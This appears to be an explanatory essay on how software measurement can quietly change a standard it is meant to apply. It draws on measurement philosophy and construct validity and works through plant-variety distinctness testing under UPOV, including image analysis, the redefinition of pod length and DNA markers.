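# How automated measurement can change the standard it is meant to apply

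## What is the difference between applying a standard and changing it?

Many institutions use a written standard to classify cases. A plant-variety office decides whether a new bean is clearly distinguishable from existing varieties, a pathologist decides whether a liver biopsy shows moderate fibrosis (scarring), and a company that builds AI systems decides whether a model's answer is helpful. Trained people used to make these decisions by looking and comparing. Software now makes some of them, or supplies the measurements used to make them, but the wording of the standard often stays the same.

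The software uses a more exact definition than the expert did, so some cases get a different result even though nobody decided to change the standard. The institution may still be applying its old standard, only more consistently, or it may in effect have adopted a new one. Which has happened depends partly on facts about the measurements and partly on what the standard originally meant.

### Standard, criterion, instrument and cases

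Suppose a packing house sells its best apples under the label "well coloured". Those words are its standard, the rule or concept it claims to apply. The operational criterion is what an apple must show in practice to get the label, given the people or software doing the sorting. With the present sorters, that might be red skin over about half the surface. The apples are the cases, and the instrument is whatever takes a reading of each one, such as a sorter's eye under a lamp or a camera connected to a program.

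Last year 30% of the apples got the label, and this year 41% did. The manager may have rewritten the label to read "coloured", or the sorters may have slipped into accepting apples that are only 40% red. A new lamp may make every apple look redder than it is, or a sunny autumn may have produced redder apples. The 41% figure fits all four explanations equally well. Only the sunny autumn would mean that the apples themselves had changed. Of the other explanations, only the rewritten label involves a decision to change the standard.

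Criterion drift is a change in the operational criterion while the written standard stays the same. The sorters' growing leniency is an example. The new lamp has the same effect, because the sorters still require an apple to look half red, but an apple now needs less red to look that way. A change of instrument therefore becomes criterion drift unless somebody notices and adjusts the cut-off to compensate. The two causes should still be distinguished, because retraining the sorters would not correct a problem with the lamp.

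In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Eran Tal distinguishes an instrument's indication from a measurement outcome. An indication is the instrument's state after the measurement process, such as the digits on a display. An outcome is a claim about the object being measured, ideally with an estimate of its uncertainty. Inferring an outcome from an indication requires assumptions about the instrument, its calibration and its surroundings, so the same indications can support different outcomes under different assumptions. For example, a reading of 0.52 on the packing house's screen describes the camera's state, and the inference that the apple is half red may be false if the lamp has changed.

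Social scientists call the problem this causes "instrumentation." Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, define it as a change in the calibration of the instrument, or in the observers or scorers, that alters the results. They compare it to the stretching of a spring scale. In studies that measure a group before and after some treatment, they distinguish it from changes in the cases themselves, which may occur because of an outside event or because the participants have grown older or more tired. One of their examples is a set of essay graders whose standards shift between the first batch and the second. As a control, they suggest shuffling the batches together and having the graders mark them without knowing which came first.

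Campbell and Stanley count a human scorer as an instrument. On that view, an office that replaces an expert with software exchanges one instrument for another, and the usual questions about calibration apply to both.

### Two ways for results to change

Suppose the scores of a large group of cases follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a fixed cut-off passes the top 30%. That cut-off is 0.524 standard deviations above the mean (the standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread). A new instrument then scores every case 0.3 standard deviations higher. The cases and the cut-off are unchanged, but the cut-off is now only 0.224 standard deviations above the new mean, so about 411 of every 1,000 cases pass instead of 300. The 111 additional cases were previously less than 0.3 standard deviations below the cut-off, and every case that passed before still passes.

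The same shift has a larger proportional effect on a rarer class. If only the top 5% had met the cut-off with the old instrument, nearly 9% would meet it with the new one.

A shift of this kind changes the totals, but cases can also change class while the totals stay the same. In a second invented example, an old method and a new one each put 300 of 1,000 cases in the upper class, but only 230 cases are in both groups. A two-by-two reclassification table shows how many cases stayed in each class and how many moved.

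| | New method: upper class | New method: lower class | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Old method: upper class** | 230 | 70 | 300 |
| **Old method: lower class** | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| **Total** | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The prevalence of the upper class, meaning its share of all cases, is 30% under both methods, even though 140 cases changed class. The new method moved 70 cases into the upper class and 70 out of it. Those moved out were almost a quarter of the cases that the old method had placed there.

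The two methods agree on 860 cases, or 86%. That sounds better than it is, because methods with no connection to each other would also agree quite often. If each put a random 30% of cases in the upper class, they would both choose "upper" for 9% of cases and both choose "lower" for 49%, which makes 58% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

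kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa does not show whether the disagreements all run in one direction, so it cannot replace the table. In the earlier example, where the new instrument reads high, the two methods agree on 889 cases out of 1,000 and kappa is about 0.76. By that measure, the instrument that raised the pass rate by more than a third is closer to the old method than the one that left the pass rate unchanged. But the table does not show which method was right about the 140 cases, some of which might have changed class if the same expert had looked at them again.

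### Why software forces a choice

A sorter can apply the standard "well coloured" for thirty years without settling what it means for an apple that is deep red on one side and green on the other. She puts the apple in one crate, a colleague might have chosen another, and if nobody compares the crates, nobody will notice the disagreement. The programmer who automates the job has to decide how the standard applies to such apples, because the program will return some output for every apple that passes the camera.

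The choice may be a formula, such as the share of the apple's surface whose hue falls within a certain range. Somebody must then decide whether the hollow around the stalk counts. (Even measuring pod length in plant testing raises such questions, because a program needs a rule for where a curved pod ends.) The choice may also be a threshold, such as 50%, or it may be contained in a set of training labels. In that case, the programmer supplies photographs of apples that sorters have already classed, and a learning algorithm fits a dividing line to them. No one writes down a number, but people still influence where the line falls by choosing the sorters and a rule for the apples on which they disagreed. Using the majority vote can produce a different line from using the senior sorter's verdict, even with the same photographs.

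In Tal's account, standardising a quantity concept means prescribing a determinate way of applying it to particular things. A vague definition adds what metrologists call definitional uncertainty, which a sharper camera does not reduce. Some concepts may be impossible to standardise in this way. Tal describes work by Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt on "Ballung" concepts, such as poverty or the quality of a PhD programme, whose scope is fuzzy and varies with context. They argue that no single metric can capture such a concept without loss of meaning, and that capturing it takes several measures, which depend on the purpose. If "well coloured" is such a concept, any one formula will cover only part of it.

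The experts had several unwritten criteria. If ten sorters have private thresholds ranging from 40% to 60% red, an apple that is 45% red passes with some of them and fails with others. A program with a threshold of 50% might pass the same share of the harvest as the ten sorters together, but it rejects every apple that is 45% red. This makes the sorting more consistent, but it also changes the outcome for those apples, which previously had a chance of passing. People's criteria can also change during the work. Shankar and colleagues found that people revise their criteria while they grade AI outputs, and gave this narrower phenomenon the name "criteria drift".

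### How a procedure comes to count as measuring something

Even in physics, it is hard to tell whether a measurement formula is the right one. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination, or the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, examined it in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU lecture notes of the same title reduce it to four steps. We want to measure a quantity X. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y. But we cannot test that law without knowing the values of both X and Y, and X is the unknown we are trying to measure.

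Early thermometers illustrate this. Their makers inferred temperature from the expansion of a liquid and marked the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water therefore agree at those two points, but they differ in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. Under a rule that a hothouse must stay above 40 degrees, the same air would be acceptable on the mercury and alcohol thermometers but too cold on the water one. Agreement on the clear cases, which are the easiest to check, did not ensure agreement in the middle of the scale.

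In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tested which thermometer liquid was most accurate by mixing freezing and boiling water in known proportions. He calculated that an equal mixture should read 40, halfway up his 80-degree scale. Mercury came closest at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton objected in 1808 that the mixtures proved little until someone had settled whether this was true.

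In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other, whatever the true temperature might be. Mercury thermometers failed this test of "comparability" because their readings depended on the type of glass. Where an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 354 and another 360.5. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340. The test's great merit is that it needs hardly any theory of heat. But as Chang points out, it may not settle which type to use, since several types could each be consistent with themselves and still disagree with one another. Image-measuring programs can have the same problem. Copies of one program will normally pass the test easily, so two different programs may both pass it and still put the line in different places.

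The conclusion to draw from this depends on what a measurement is taken to be. The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that a concept means no more than the operations by which we measure it. It follows, as Chang explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), that a second set of operations defines a second concept, which strictly should have its own name. On that view, replacing an expert with software always changes the standard. Bridgman allowed scientists to keep the old name if the new operations gave the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both could apply, but he considered this justification merely practical. The reclassification table is one way to check his condition, and the 140 cases would be hard to reconcile with it.

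Most philosophers now reject operationalism as a theory of meaning. One objection is that it makes every instrument automatically reliable, since an operation that defines a concept cannot mismeasure it. Realists hold that measurement estimates a property that exists whatever method we use, so they can say what an error is and describe a new method as an improvement on the old one. But realism alone provides no way to tell which of two disagreeing instruments gives the better estimate, and the coordination problem began with that difficulty.

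Chang answers this historically. People started with the feeling of hot and cold, built crude instruments that mostly agreed with it, and then used those instruments to correct the feeling. He calls this process "epistemic iteration", and it begins from respect for the existing system of knowledge. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of notes to his closing chapters, distinguishes two possible results. Enrichment refines the starting system without contradicting it, while self-correction alters its content. This seems the most accurate description of how measurement has improved, but it doesn't draw a clear line between applying a standard and changing it, since the same thermometer that made "hot" more exact was also used to correct people's sense of touch. Physicists could accept this because nobody's licence or diagnosis depended on how hot something had felt.

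### Construct validity

Psychologists face the same circularity but have much weaker laws to rely on. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how to defend the claim that a test measures an attribute, such as anxiety, when there is no fully adequate outside measure of it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score responds to the attribute it is named after rather than to something else.

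Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That figure needs no interpretation as a prediction of sweating, but the claim that the test measures *proneness to anxiety* does, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. If the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, ambition looks like a poor explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations around a construct its "nomological network", and scores that fit this network are evidence of validity. Validity is a matter of degree. For example, if creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge,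 then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in its scores is unrelated to creativity.

If one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second person that a test of aggressiveness is valid will convince the first that it is not. More data will not settle the dispute, because they disagree about the standard.

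Researchers have since applied the concept to benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) apply it to abstract abilities such as reasoning. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), their review of 445 language-model benchmarks found that more than half had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and that slightly under half had no reported validation. Such benchmarks have an exact operational criterion but no agreed standard to compare it with.

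Cronbach and Meehl also describe how a measure can become more trusted than the judgement first used to validate it. People accepted the mercury thermometer because it agreed roughly with the sense of touch. They then found that observers agreed more about its readings than about how hot things felt, and that it gave more regular melting points. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale gained acceptance because children's scores tended to match their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists would look for what was distorting the teachers' view. Cronbach and Meehl call this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, "but in a legitimate and fruitful way".

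### Judgement as evidence and judgement as part of the standard

The bootstraps argument works only if there is something independent of the expert's opinion that the new measure can capture more accurately than the expert does. A tumour, for example, is present or absent whatever the pathologist thinks. Her judgement may be the best evidence available, and so serve as the reference standard for checking a new method, but it can still be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as compulsively rigid, partly because the man straightened a blotter on the desk. They remark that "compulsive rigidity" does not mean "social stimulus value to psychiatrists". A test that disagrees with the psychiatrist may therefore be more accurate than he is.

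If a fruit show gives its prize to the apple that experienced judges find most attractive, their judgement is part of what the standard means. A program might predict their choice very well, but it could not discover that they had been wrong all along, because there is no attractiveness apart from their responses for them to be wrong about.

The philosopher Crispin Wright has tried to make this contrast precise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* gives the example of a square surface, which has its shape independently of human responses. For other concepts, truth and judgement are more closely tied. *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, & self-knowledge*, a set of notes from the University of Notre Dame, describes Wright's "basic equation", on which a statement is true if and only if anyone in suitable conditions would believe it. This equation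 might hold for squares too, since careful people in good light rarely get them wrong. Wright therefore also considers the order of determination, meaning whether people believe the statement because it is true or it is true because people in those conditions would believe it.

Judges can be wrong even when their judgement is part of the standard. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that he accepted that courts exercise discretion and even make rules at the margins, but denied that this turns adjudication into such a game. Wright's "suitable conditions" also allow for error. A fruit judge who is tired, or who sees the apple in bad light, can misapply a standard that judges' responses define, and software may help to catch the mistake.

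The interpretation of the 140 reclassified cases therefore depends on whether competent experts, rested and with a good view of a case, could all be wrong about it. If they could, the institution needs evidence other than expert opinion, such as what later happened to the patients. If they could not, a program that overrules them has departed from the standard, however consistent it is. Many standards combine matters that experts could all get wrong with matters they could not. The amount of scar tissue in a liver does not depend on anyone's opinion, but people chose the cutoff for "moderate" scarring. Software could measure the scar tissue more accurately than any pathologist and still use a different cutoff.

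## What happens to a plant characteristic when software measures it?

A breeder who develops a new bean or rose can apply for exclusive rights to sell it. The office handling the application decides whether the plant is a new variety, mainly by growing it next to older ones and comparing them. The common rules for this examination come from the International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants (UPOV, from its French initials). The examination covers distinctness, uniformity and stability, so it is called DUS testing.

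Some offices now take part of their measurements from photographs and scans, and a 2012 UPOV survey found that more than ten member states did so routinely. But in UPOV's *Toward Numerical Practices in Variety Testing* (2020), a French expert described a large majority of the tests in the European Union as manual and based on visual inspection. Where software now does the measuring, the legal test has not changed, but the definition of the characteristic being measured sometimes has.

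### The legal test

UPOV's *Growing Trial Examination Guidance for Protecting New Plant Varieties* requires a new variety to be distinct from all varieties that are "a matter of common knowledge" anywhere in the world when the breeder files the application. Australia's statute requires it to be "clearly distinguishable" from them, and neither phrase includes a number.

UPOV publishes test guidelines for each species or group of related plants that list the characteristics examiners compare, which are defined features such as pod length or flower colour. For each characteristic, the examiner records the variety's state as a whole number called a note. On a length scale, for example, 3 can stand for short, 5 for medium and 7 for long, with 4 and 6 for the states in between.

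According to Macdonald (2024), in *Ownership and Objectivity*, the law requires a candidate to differ clearly from each existing variety in at least one characteristic, which generally means a difference of at least two notes. A bean with note 5 for pod length would therefore normally be distinct from a bean with note 3 or 7, but not from one with note 4 or 6. If its pods are as long as those of an existing variety, it can still pass by differing clearly from that variety in another characteristic.

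### What trained judgement adds

Macdonald, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, interviewed examiners and officials in Australia, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and visited their testing sites. An Australian official told him that a feature that is either present or absent is easy to judge. Plant height is less clear. The official would consider a short variety and a medium one distinct because they are two states apart, but said that ultimately "it's up to the examiner to be satisfied".

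One of Australia's Qualified Persons, the accredited experts who run most of the country's growing trials, described a stricter practice. If two varieties differed only in leaf length, one medium and the other long, the office would probably not accept the difference as enough, because the climate at the trial site might explain it. On a scale with a state between medium and long, those leaves are also two notes apart, so a gap that is enough for plant height may be too small for leaf length.

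Qualified Persons also weighed the number of differences, their size and their commercial value. A program that returned "distinct" whenever two notes differed by two would follow the usual rule exactly but pass some varieties that these experts would expect the office to reject. The interviews show that the two-note rule is only part of the criterion used in practice, but not how often the other considerations change a decision.

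Experts also use judgement before anyone measures a plant, when they choose the existing varieties to grow beside the candidate. Australian trials often include only one to four of these comparators, while European centres grow many, and sometimes the whole reference collection for a species. The Australian official called this choice the most important thing to get right in an application. If the trial leaves out the most similar existing variety, the candidate may pass even if every measurement is accurate. One Qualified Person recalled a case where they thought somebody had chosen the wrong comparators.

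### From a photograph to a note

UPOV's *Trial Design and Techniques Used in the Examination of Distinctness* (2022) describes image analysis as an "advanced ruler". In a fully automated system, the examiner only photographs or scans the plant parts, and the computer calculates the characteristics. In a semi-automated system, the examiner also marks points on the screen, such as the two ends of a leaf.

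The first step is to record every image with the same camera, lens, distance and lighting. Even the position of the plant can matter. For example, a program may work only if the pods lie horizontally with their beaks (the pointed tips) towards the left.

The computer measures in pixels, so it needs a scale. UPOV prefers an object of known size, such as a coin, that the software can find in the image automatically. Suppose a coin 24 mm wide covers 480 pixels. Each pixel then represents 0.05 mm, and a pod 2,400 pixels long measures 120 mm. If a shadow makes the coin look 2% wider than it is, every pod in that image will measure about 2% too short. In UPOV's *Revision of document TGP/8* (2014), a set of presentations by four testing offices, Czech examiners listed the shade of the coin among their early problems. They improved the lighting and darkened the room.

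The program next separates the plant from the background, a step called segmentation. A simple method is to treat every pixel on one side of a brightness threshold as plant. If the light changes, some pixels end up in the wrong group. For example, if a dimmer lamp added a five-pixel rim around a pod 120 mm long and 12 mm wide, the measured length and width would each rise by 0.5 mm, which is 0.4% of the length but 4% of the width. The ratio of length to width, a common measure of shape, would fall from 10 to 9.6. UPOV advises offices to check the segmented images and to light the plant from behind when only its outline matters.

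The program then computes the characteristic. Pod length seems to require only counting pixels, but other features need a formula. In the same set of presentations, the French testing body GEVES assessed how finely divided a carrot leaf is by dividing the leaf's area by its perimeter. Two dense leaves scored about 3.5, two half-dense leaves 2.5 and two loose leaves 1.2, so the formula separated these six leaves very well. But the score also depends on size, because doubling every dimension of a leaf multiplies its area by four and its perimeter by only two. A leaf with the same shape as a dense one, but only 71% as long and wide, would get the score of a half-dense leaf, even though an examiner would probably still call it dense.

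Finally, somebody has to convert the measurements into notes by choosing the range of measurements each note covers. Offices have done this in different ways. In 2015 UPOV's Technical Committee welcomed a plan to compare participants' results from a practical exercise on this kind of data processing.

### A more mathematical definition

UPOV's *Revision of Document TGP/8* (2015) includes draft guidance on image analysis in which European Union experts described how automation can alter a characteristic. They observed that software sometimes needs "a more precise and mathematical definition of the characteristic" than a human expert does, and they gave two examples.

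An office can redefine pod length as the length of the pod's medial axis, the line that runs along its middle, without the stem. The height of an onion also needs a definition, because an onion narrows gradually into its neck and has no obvious top. In a method published in 1996, Van der Heijden, Vossepoel and Polder placed the top at the bending point of the shoulder. An examiner would probably choose nearly the same spot on an onion with abrupt shoulders, but there is more room for disagreement when the bulb slopes gently into its neck.

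UPOV's experts therefore advised checking for bias between genotypes, here meaning varieties with different genetic make-up. The new measurement may match the old one exactly for some varieties and differ systematically for others.

Suppose two bean pods each measure 12 cm from end to end. One is straight and the other bends through a quarter of a circle. If examiners lay pods against a ruler without straightening them, the two have the same length. The length of the middle line follows from the angle θ through which the pod bends:

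length along the middle line = end-to-end length × (θ/2) / sin(θ/2), with θ in radians

For a quarter circle this gives 12 × 0.785 / 0.707, or about 13.3 cm. The table also shows the result for smaller bends. It uses an invented scale on which note 5 covers lengths from 11.7 to 12.3 cm, note 6 from 12.3 to 12.9 cm and note 7 from 12.9 to 13.5 cm.

| Bend of the pod | End to end | Note | Along the middle line | Note |
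|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight | 12.0 cm | 5 | 12.0 cm | 5 |
| 30 degrees | 12.0 cm | 5 | 12.1 cm | 5 |
| 60 degrees | 12.0 cm | 5 | 12.6 cm | 6 |
| 90 degrees | 12.0 cm | 5 | 13.3 cm | 7 |

Under the ruler definition, a variety with straight pods and one with quarter-circle pods have the same length. Under the new definition they are two notes apart, which is normally enough to make them distinct. If each note covered a centimetre, with note 5 running from 11.5 to 12.5 cm, they would be only one note apart, and the change of definition would not be enough to make them distinct.

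The new definition can also remove a difference. A straight pod 13.3 cm long scores two notes higher than the quarter-circle pod when an examiner uses a ruler, but the two pods are equally long along their middle lines. A breeder who relied on pod length to show that the pair was distinct could no longer do so under the new definition.

There is a good case for measuring along the middle line. The end-to-end distance measured with a ruler depends on a pod's curvature as well as its length, so a botanist who wants to know how long the pod grew would surely prefer the middle-line figure of 13.3 cm. If a guideline lists curvature as a separate characteristic, measuring along the middle line also keeps the two separate. These are reasons to adopt a better definition of length, but they do not show that examiners who used a ruler were applying the middle-line definition badly.

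The kind of bias matters because distinctness depends on a comparison. If a camera overmeasures every pod by 0.5 cm, the difference between any two varieties in the trial is still correct. The French expert argued similarly in the 2020 paper that DUS testing classifies varieties, so it can use cheap sensors that distort the data as long as the classification does not suffer. This works if the distortion affects all varieties alike, because an office can compensate by moving the boundaries between notes. But moving the boundaries cannot undo a change that increases the measured length of bent pods but not straight ones.

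To check the software, UPOV suggests plotting hand measurements against computer measurements, with a fitted line and a line showing where the two would be equal. An average could hide the problem. In a trial of 18 varieties with straight pods and two with pods bent into a quarter circle, the computer's readings would exceed the ruler's by little more than 1 mm on average, even though the two bent varieties would each be 13 mm off. Those two would stand out on the plot, if the office had included bent-pod varieties in the check.

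### What UPOV adopted

The draft also contained a rule that examiners should be able to examine by eye or by hand any characteristic that software measures, and that guidelines should explain the characteristic in terms all DUS experts can understand. Paragraph 19, however, presented image analysis as a way to assess more complex features that are harder to see or measure, such as the full outline of an onion, recorded as its width at many points along its length. It also mentioned the area of infection on a leaf and the share of the ground that foliage covers.

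UPOV's editorial committee noted the contradiction in January 2015 and recommended deleting paragraph 19. In March the Technical Committee approved the guidance, provided that paragraph was deleted. UPOV's *TGP Documents* (2016) put the text forward for adoption by UPOV's governing Council that October. It is section 11 of Part II in the version the Council adopted on 28 October 2022, which includes the rule about eye and hand but not paragraph 19.

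The adopted text also keeps the passage on mathematical definitions, including the pod, the onion and the check for bias. UPOV considers a change in the definition of a characteristic "not a problem" as long as it is "known and accounted for". Offices should generally consult crop experts about a redefinition and check whether the guideline needs a minor modification. The adopted version omits the words "with UPOV", which follow "check" in the 2015 document.

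The rule about eye and hand prevents an office from basing distinctness on a feature that only a computer can detect. It restricts new definitions of old features much less. The redefined pod length satisfies the rule because an examiner can measure a pod along its middle line with a piece of thread. Yet under the new definition, two varieties can receive different notes when they received the same note under the ruler measurement.

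"Accounted for" could mean several things in practice. Offices keep descriptions of existing varieties and use them to decide which ones to grow beside a candidate. Suppose an office used a ruler years ago to describe a variety with quarter-circle pods and gave it note 5. If the same variety is measured again along the middle line, it gets note 7, and the records would make it look like two distinct varieties. An office can avoid this by measuring the old varieties again or by recording which definition was used for each note. It could also compare only plants that grew in the same trial and were measured with the same software.

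In June 2026, UPOV's *Report* (2026) recorded that its working party on testing methods had agreed UPOV could develop guidance on more techniques for the same document. The working party invited China to identify missing topics, with support from ten other members and the International Seed Federation.

### How closely hand and computer agree

In a pilot using existing images, Naktuinbouw, the Dutch testing body, compared software and hand measurements of cannabis leaves, which examiners use to group similar varieties. The program finds the middle leaflet of each leaf and measures its length and width. In UPOV's *Phenotyping and Image Analysis at Naktuinbouw* (2026), a Dutch expert reported an error of about 1% for length and about 11% for width, relative to measurements by hand.

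An 11% error is proportionally as large as the difference between the straight pod and the quarter-circle pod. It might matter less than that suggests, because random errors partly cancel out when an examiner averages many leaves. The Dutch team pointed out that people measure width less consistently than length, so part of the 11% may come from the hand measurements. Folded leaves may also contribute, because they look too narrow to a camera. If the leaves of one variety fold more than those of another, averaging will not remove the error. The team suggested pressing the leaves under a glass plate or using a depth camera.

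Zsolt Szani of Nébih, the Hungarian testing office, encountered errors that depended on the variety. Szani's *Phenotyping concept for strengthening the plant variety protection chain* (2025) describes a neural network that finds eleven reference points on the image of an apple. Ordinary image analysis then uses the points to calculate nine characteristics, including the fruit's height and the depth of the cavity around its stalk. The test set contained ten images of each of 15 varieties.

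Flesh colour caused errors in the first version of the network. A later version recognised large apples well but not small ones, and the next handled small apples but not asymmetric ones. Szani's team recalibrated the network ten times, with 10,000 to 50,000 training cycles each time, before it could handle all three. Apple varieties differ in flesh colour, size and symmetry, so an office that had adopted an early version would have measured some breeders' apples accurately and others badly. Fifteen varieties are also a small sample of the world's apples. For an algorithm that separates the parts of a bean pod, UPOV advises testing on a large number of genotypes from the reference collection, and the same seems right for apples.

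Cost, as well as accuracy, can be a reason to automate. The Scottish agency SASA began with the pods, leaflets and stipules (small leaf-like growths) of peas, and in 2014 it reported to UPOV how automation had changed its workload. Recording 12 characters by hand took 1,529 minutes. The automated method took 2,157 minutes but recorded 55 characters, and the cost per character fell from £76 to £29 at 2003–04 rates. The saving comes from taking many measurements from one image, which fits the French expert's remark that an examiner can often observe a single characteristic faster than a computer can photograph and process it.

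Measuring more characteristics also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Suppose two varieties are really the same, and each characteristic independently has a 1% chance of showing a difference between them. The chance of at least one false difference is 11% with 12 characteristics and 42% with 55. Real plant measurements are related, since long pods tend to come with other long parts, so the true increase would be smaller. The added risk is still a reason to limit the test to characteristics in the guideline, as UPOV generally does for shapes that software measures.

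SASA also expected greater accuracy and consistency to lead to "greater discrimination" between varieties. This helps if it reveals differences that examiners had missed through careless measurement, but it may also make smaller differences count. Suppose pod lengths within a variety have a standard deviation of 1 cm. If an examiner measures 20 pods of each variety, the averages must differ by about 0.6 cm for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If a scanner measures 200 pods of each, 0.2 cm is enough. Statistics cannot determine whether 0.2 cm is a *clear* difference.

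The combined over-years criterion, a method in UPOV's guidance, is a partial safeguard. It bases the required difference on how much varieties' results fluctuate from year to year, and measuring more pods in a single summer does not average out the effects of that summer's weather. The method applies to measured characteristics, and automation can bring more characteristics under such tests. In 2014 Naktuinbouw was developing a system to measure eight features of onion bulbs, including height, neck width and the shape of the root end, which its examiners had until then judged only by eye. One stated benefit was that examiners could also analyse the results statistically.

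### The tools of 2025 and 2026

In the cases that members reported to UPOV in 2025 and 2026, examiners still make the final decision, although the tools affect it to different degrees. A program in Macdonald's article comes closest to automating the decision. It uses measurements and categories from a trial of succulents and carnivorous plants to determine whether a variety is distinct, uniform and stable under UPOV's protocols, but someone still has to choose the comparison varieties and supply the data.

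The Korea Seed & Variety Service has built separate programs for size and colour. Choe (2026), in *Image Analysis in DUS Testing*, explains that the size software is meant to replace manual measurement, so its numbers can serve directly as evidence of distinctness. The latest version measures 11 characteristics, up from eight in 2023. The service has distributed its tools to 246 organisations, including seed companies and breeding institutes.

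The colour program has a more limited role. An examiner normally compares a petal with the Royal Horticultural Society's colour chart and picks the nearest match. The Korean program first corrects the image with a card of 24 known colours. It reads the colour of every pixel in the area the user selected, keeps the 20 most common values and matches them with the closest of 920 chart colours. It then recommends representative colours based on how much of the area each covers. UPOV reported in June 2026 that the DUS examiner confirms the result.

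Ranking colours by area is also a definition. An examiner may notice a small dark blotch at the base of a petal first, but the program could list it last. The examiner can correct this, so the software's effect depends on how often examiners reject its suggestions. A Qualified Person who uses a similar camera told Macdonald that it offers several chart colours, leaves the user to pick the closest, and takes out some of the guesswork. Experts disagree about flower colour, so a common starting point may well make them more consistent, but it may also lead them to make the same mistakes.

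Naktuinbouw is developing a model that searches photographs of flowers for existing varieties similar to a new one. The photographs were not taken with AI in mind, and the examiners' earlier descriptions served as their labels. Some categories had very few examples, the backgrounds varied, and many pictures had no ruler, so the model could not use them to judge size. When the model was useful, its first ten suggestions often included relevant varieties. It had trouble with faint spots and with flower parts that hid one another. The Dutch expert concluded that it was not yet reliable enough to select similar varieties on its own, but that examiners could soon use it alongside their own search.

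This model could still considerably affect the outcome, even though it does not measure a characteristic or compare two notes. If examiners came to rely on its list, and the list omitted the closest existing variety, the trial would test the candidate against the wrong plants. Such an error is hard to discover afterwards because the trial data include nothing about the missing variety.

Argentina and Uruguay instead use images of seeds to identify which known variety a batch belongs to. Argentina's soybean model agreed sufficiently with DNA markers for the varieties in its training data, but it needs calibration for any others. Inspectors will use it as a first screen of seed on the market, and they will send a batch for a DNA test if it has no match or does not match its declared variety. Uruguay's similar method for wheat, barley and soybean identified all the reference samples correctly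 and agreed closely with the declared varieties in large-scale monitoring.

Neither result bears directly on distinctness. Identification starts from a list of varieties that an office has already accepted, and any consistent difference between them is enough, however slight. A program might separate two soybean varieties by a pattern in the seed coat that no examiner could see. That would help an inspector identify the seed in a sack, but it would not make the varieties distinct under UPOV's rule about eye and hand.

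## Can DNA decide that two plant varieties are distinct?

Unlike a camera that measures a bean pod, a genetic test may not measure any feature that a grower would recognise. A laboratory reads a plant's DNA at chosen places, called markers, where plants of the same species can carry different versions of the sequence. Many markers have no known connection to how the plant looks or grows.

Two varieties can have the same note for every characteristic in the guideline and still differ at many DNA markers. If a laboratory can tell them apart every time, an office needs a reason to say they are not "clearly distinguishable".

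### A few markers are enough

UPOV's *Possible Use of Molecular Markers in the Examination of Distinctness* (2011) describes two early studies. Dutch experts could tell 76 rose varieties apart with a small number of markers, except where one variety was a mutant of another. British experts used eight markers to separate 40 wheat varieties, except for one pair of sister lines.

With enough markers, a DNA test can distinguish even closely related varieties. If two varieties differ at only 1% of all possible markers, and the markers vary independently, the chance of finding at least one difference with n markers is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 8% for eight markers and 99% for 500. The actual chance rises more slowly because plants tend to inherit neighbouring markers together, but a barley DNA chip can now test more than 40,000. These differences would be real, unlike the false ones that turn up when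 an office measures many plant parts.

The mutant roses present the opposite problem, because examiners accept such pairs as distinct but the markers did not separate them. In *New technology in DUS testing*, Wallace, who leads variety testing at the British crop research institute NIAB, writes that a DNA profile cannot entirely replace the growing trial, partly because two varieties that look different may have the same profile. The visible and genetic tests thus disagree in both directions, so no genetic threshold would reproduce the examiners' decisions.

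### Why UPOV did not accept markers as characteristics

The Dutch experts proposed using markers in the same way as flower colour or leaf length. An office would read a fixed set of seven markers in two plants of the candidate rose. If the candidate showed at least three differences from every existing variety, it would be distinct. Otherwise, the office would add a second set of seven markers, and only candidates that still showed too few differences would go to a growing trial for distinctness.

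Requiring three differences protected against chance mutations. At an assumed mutation rate of 1 in 10,000, three particular mutations would occur together in about one plant in a trillion. The British proposal for wheat was less cautious, since a difference at a single marker might have been enough.

In April 2002 a UPOV group of technical and legal experts could not agree on whether either proposal complied with the UPOV Convention or would weaken breeders' protection. Some were concerned that the approach would put no limit on the number of markers available for telling varieties apart, and that the differences might not appear in the plants themselves. UPOV's committees agreed with the group's conclusions, and markers have not become characteristics in their own right.

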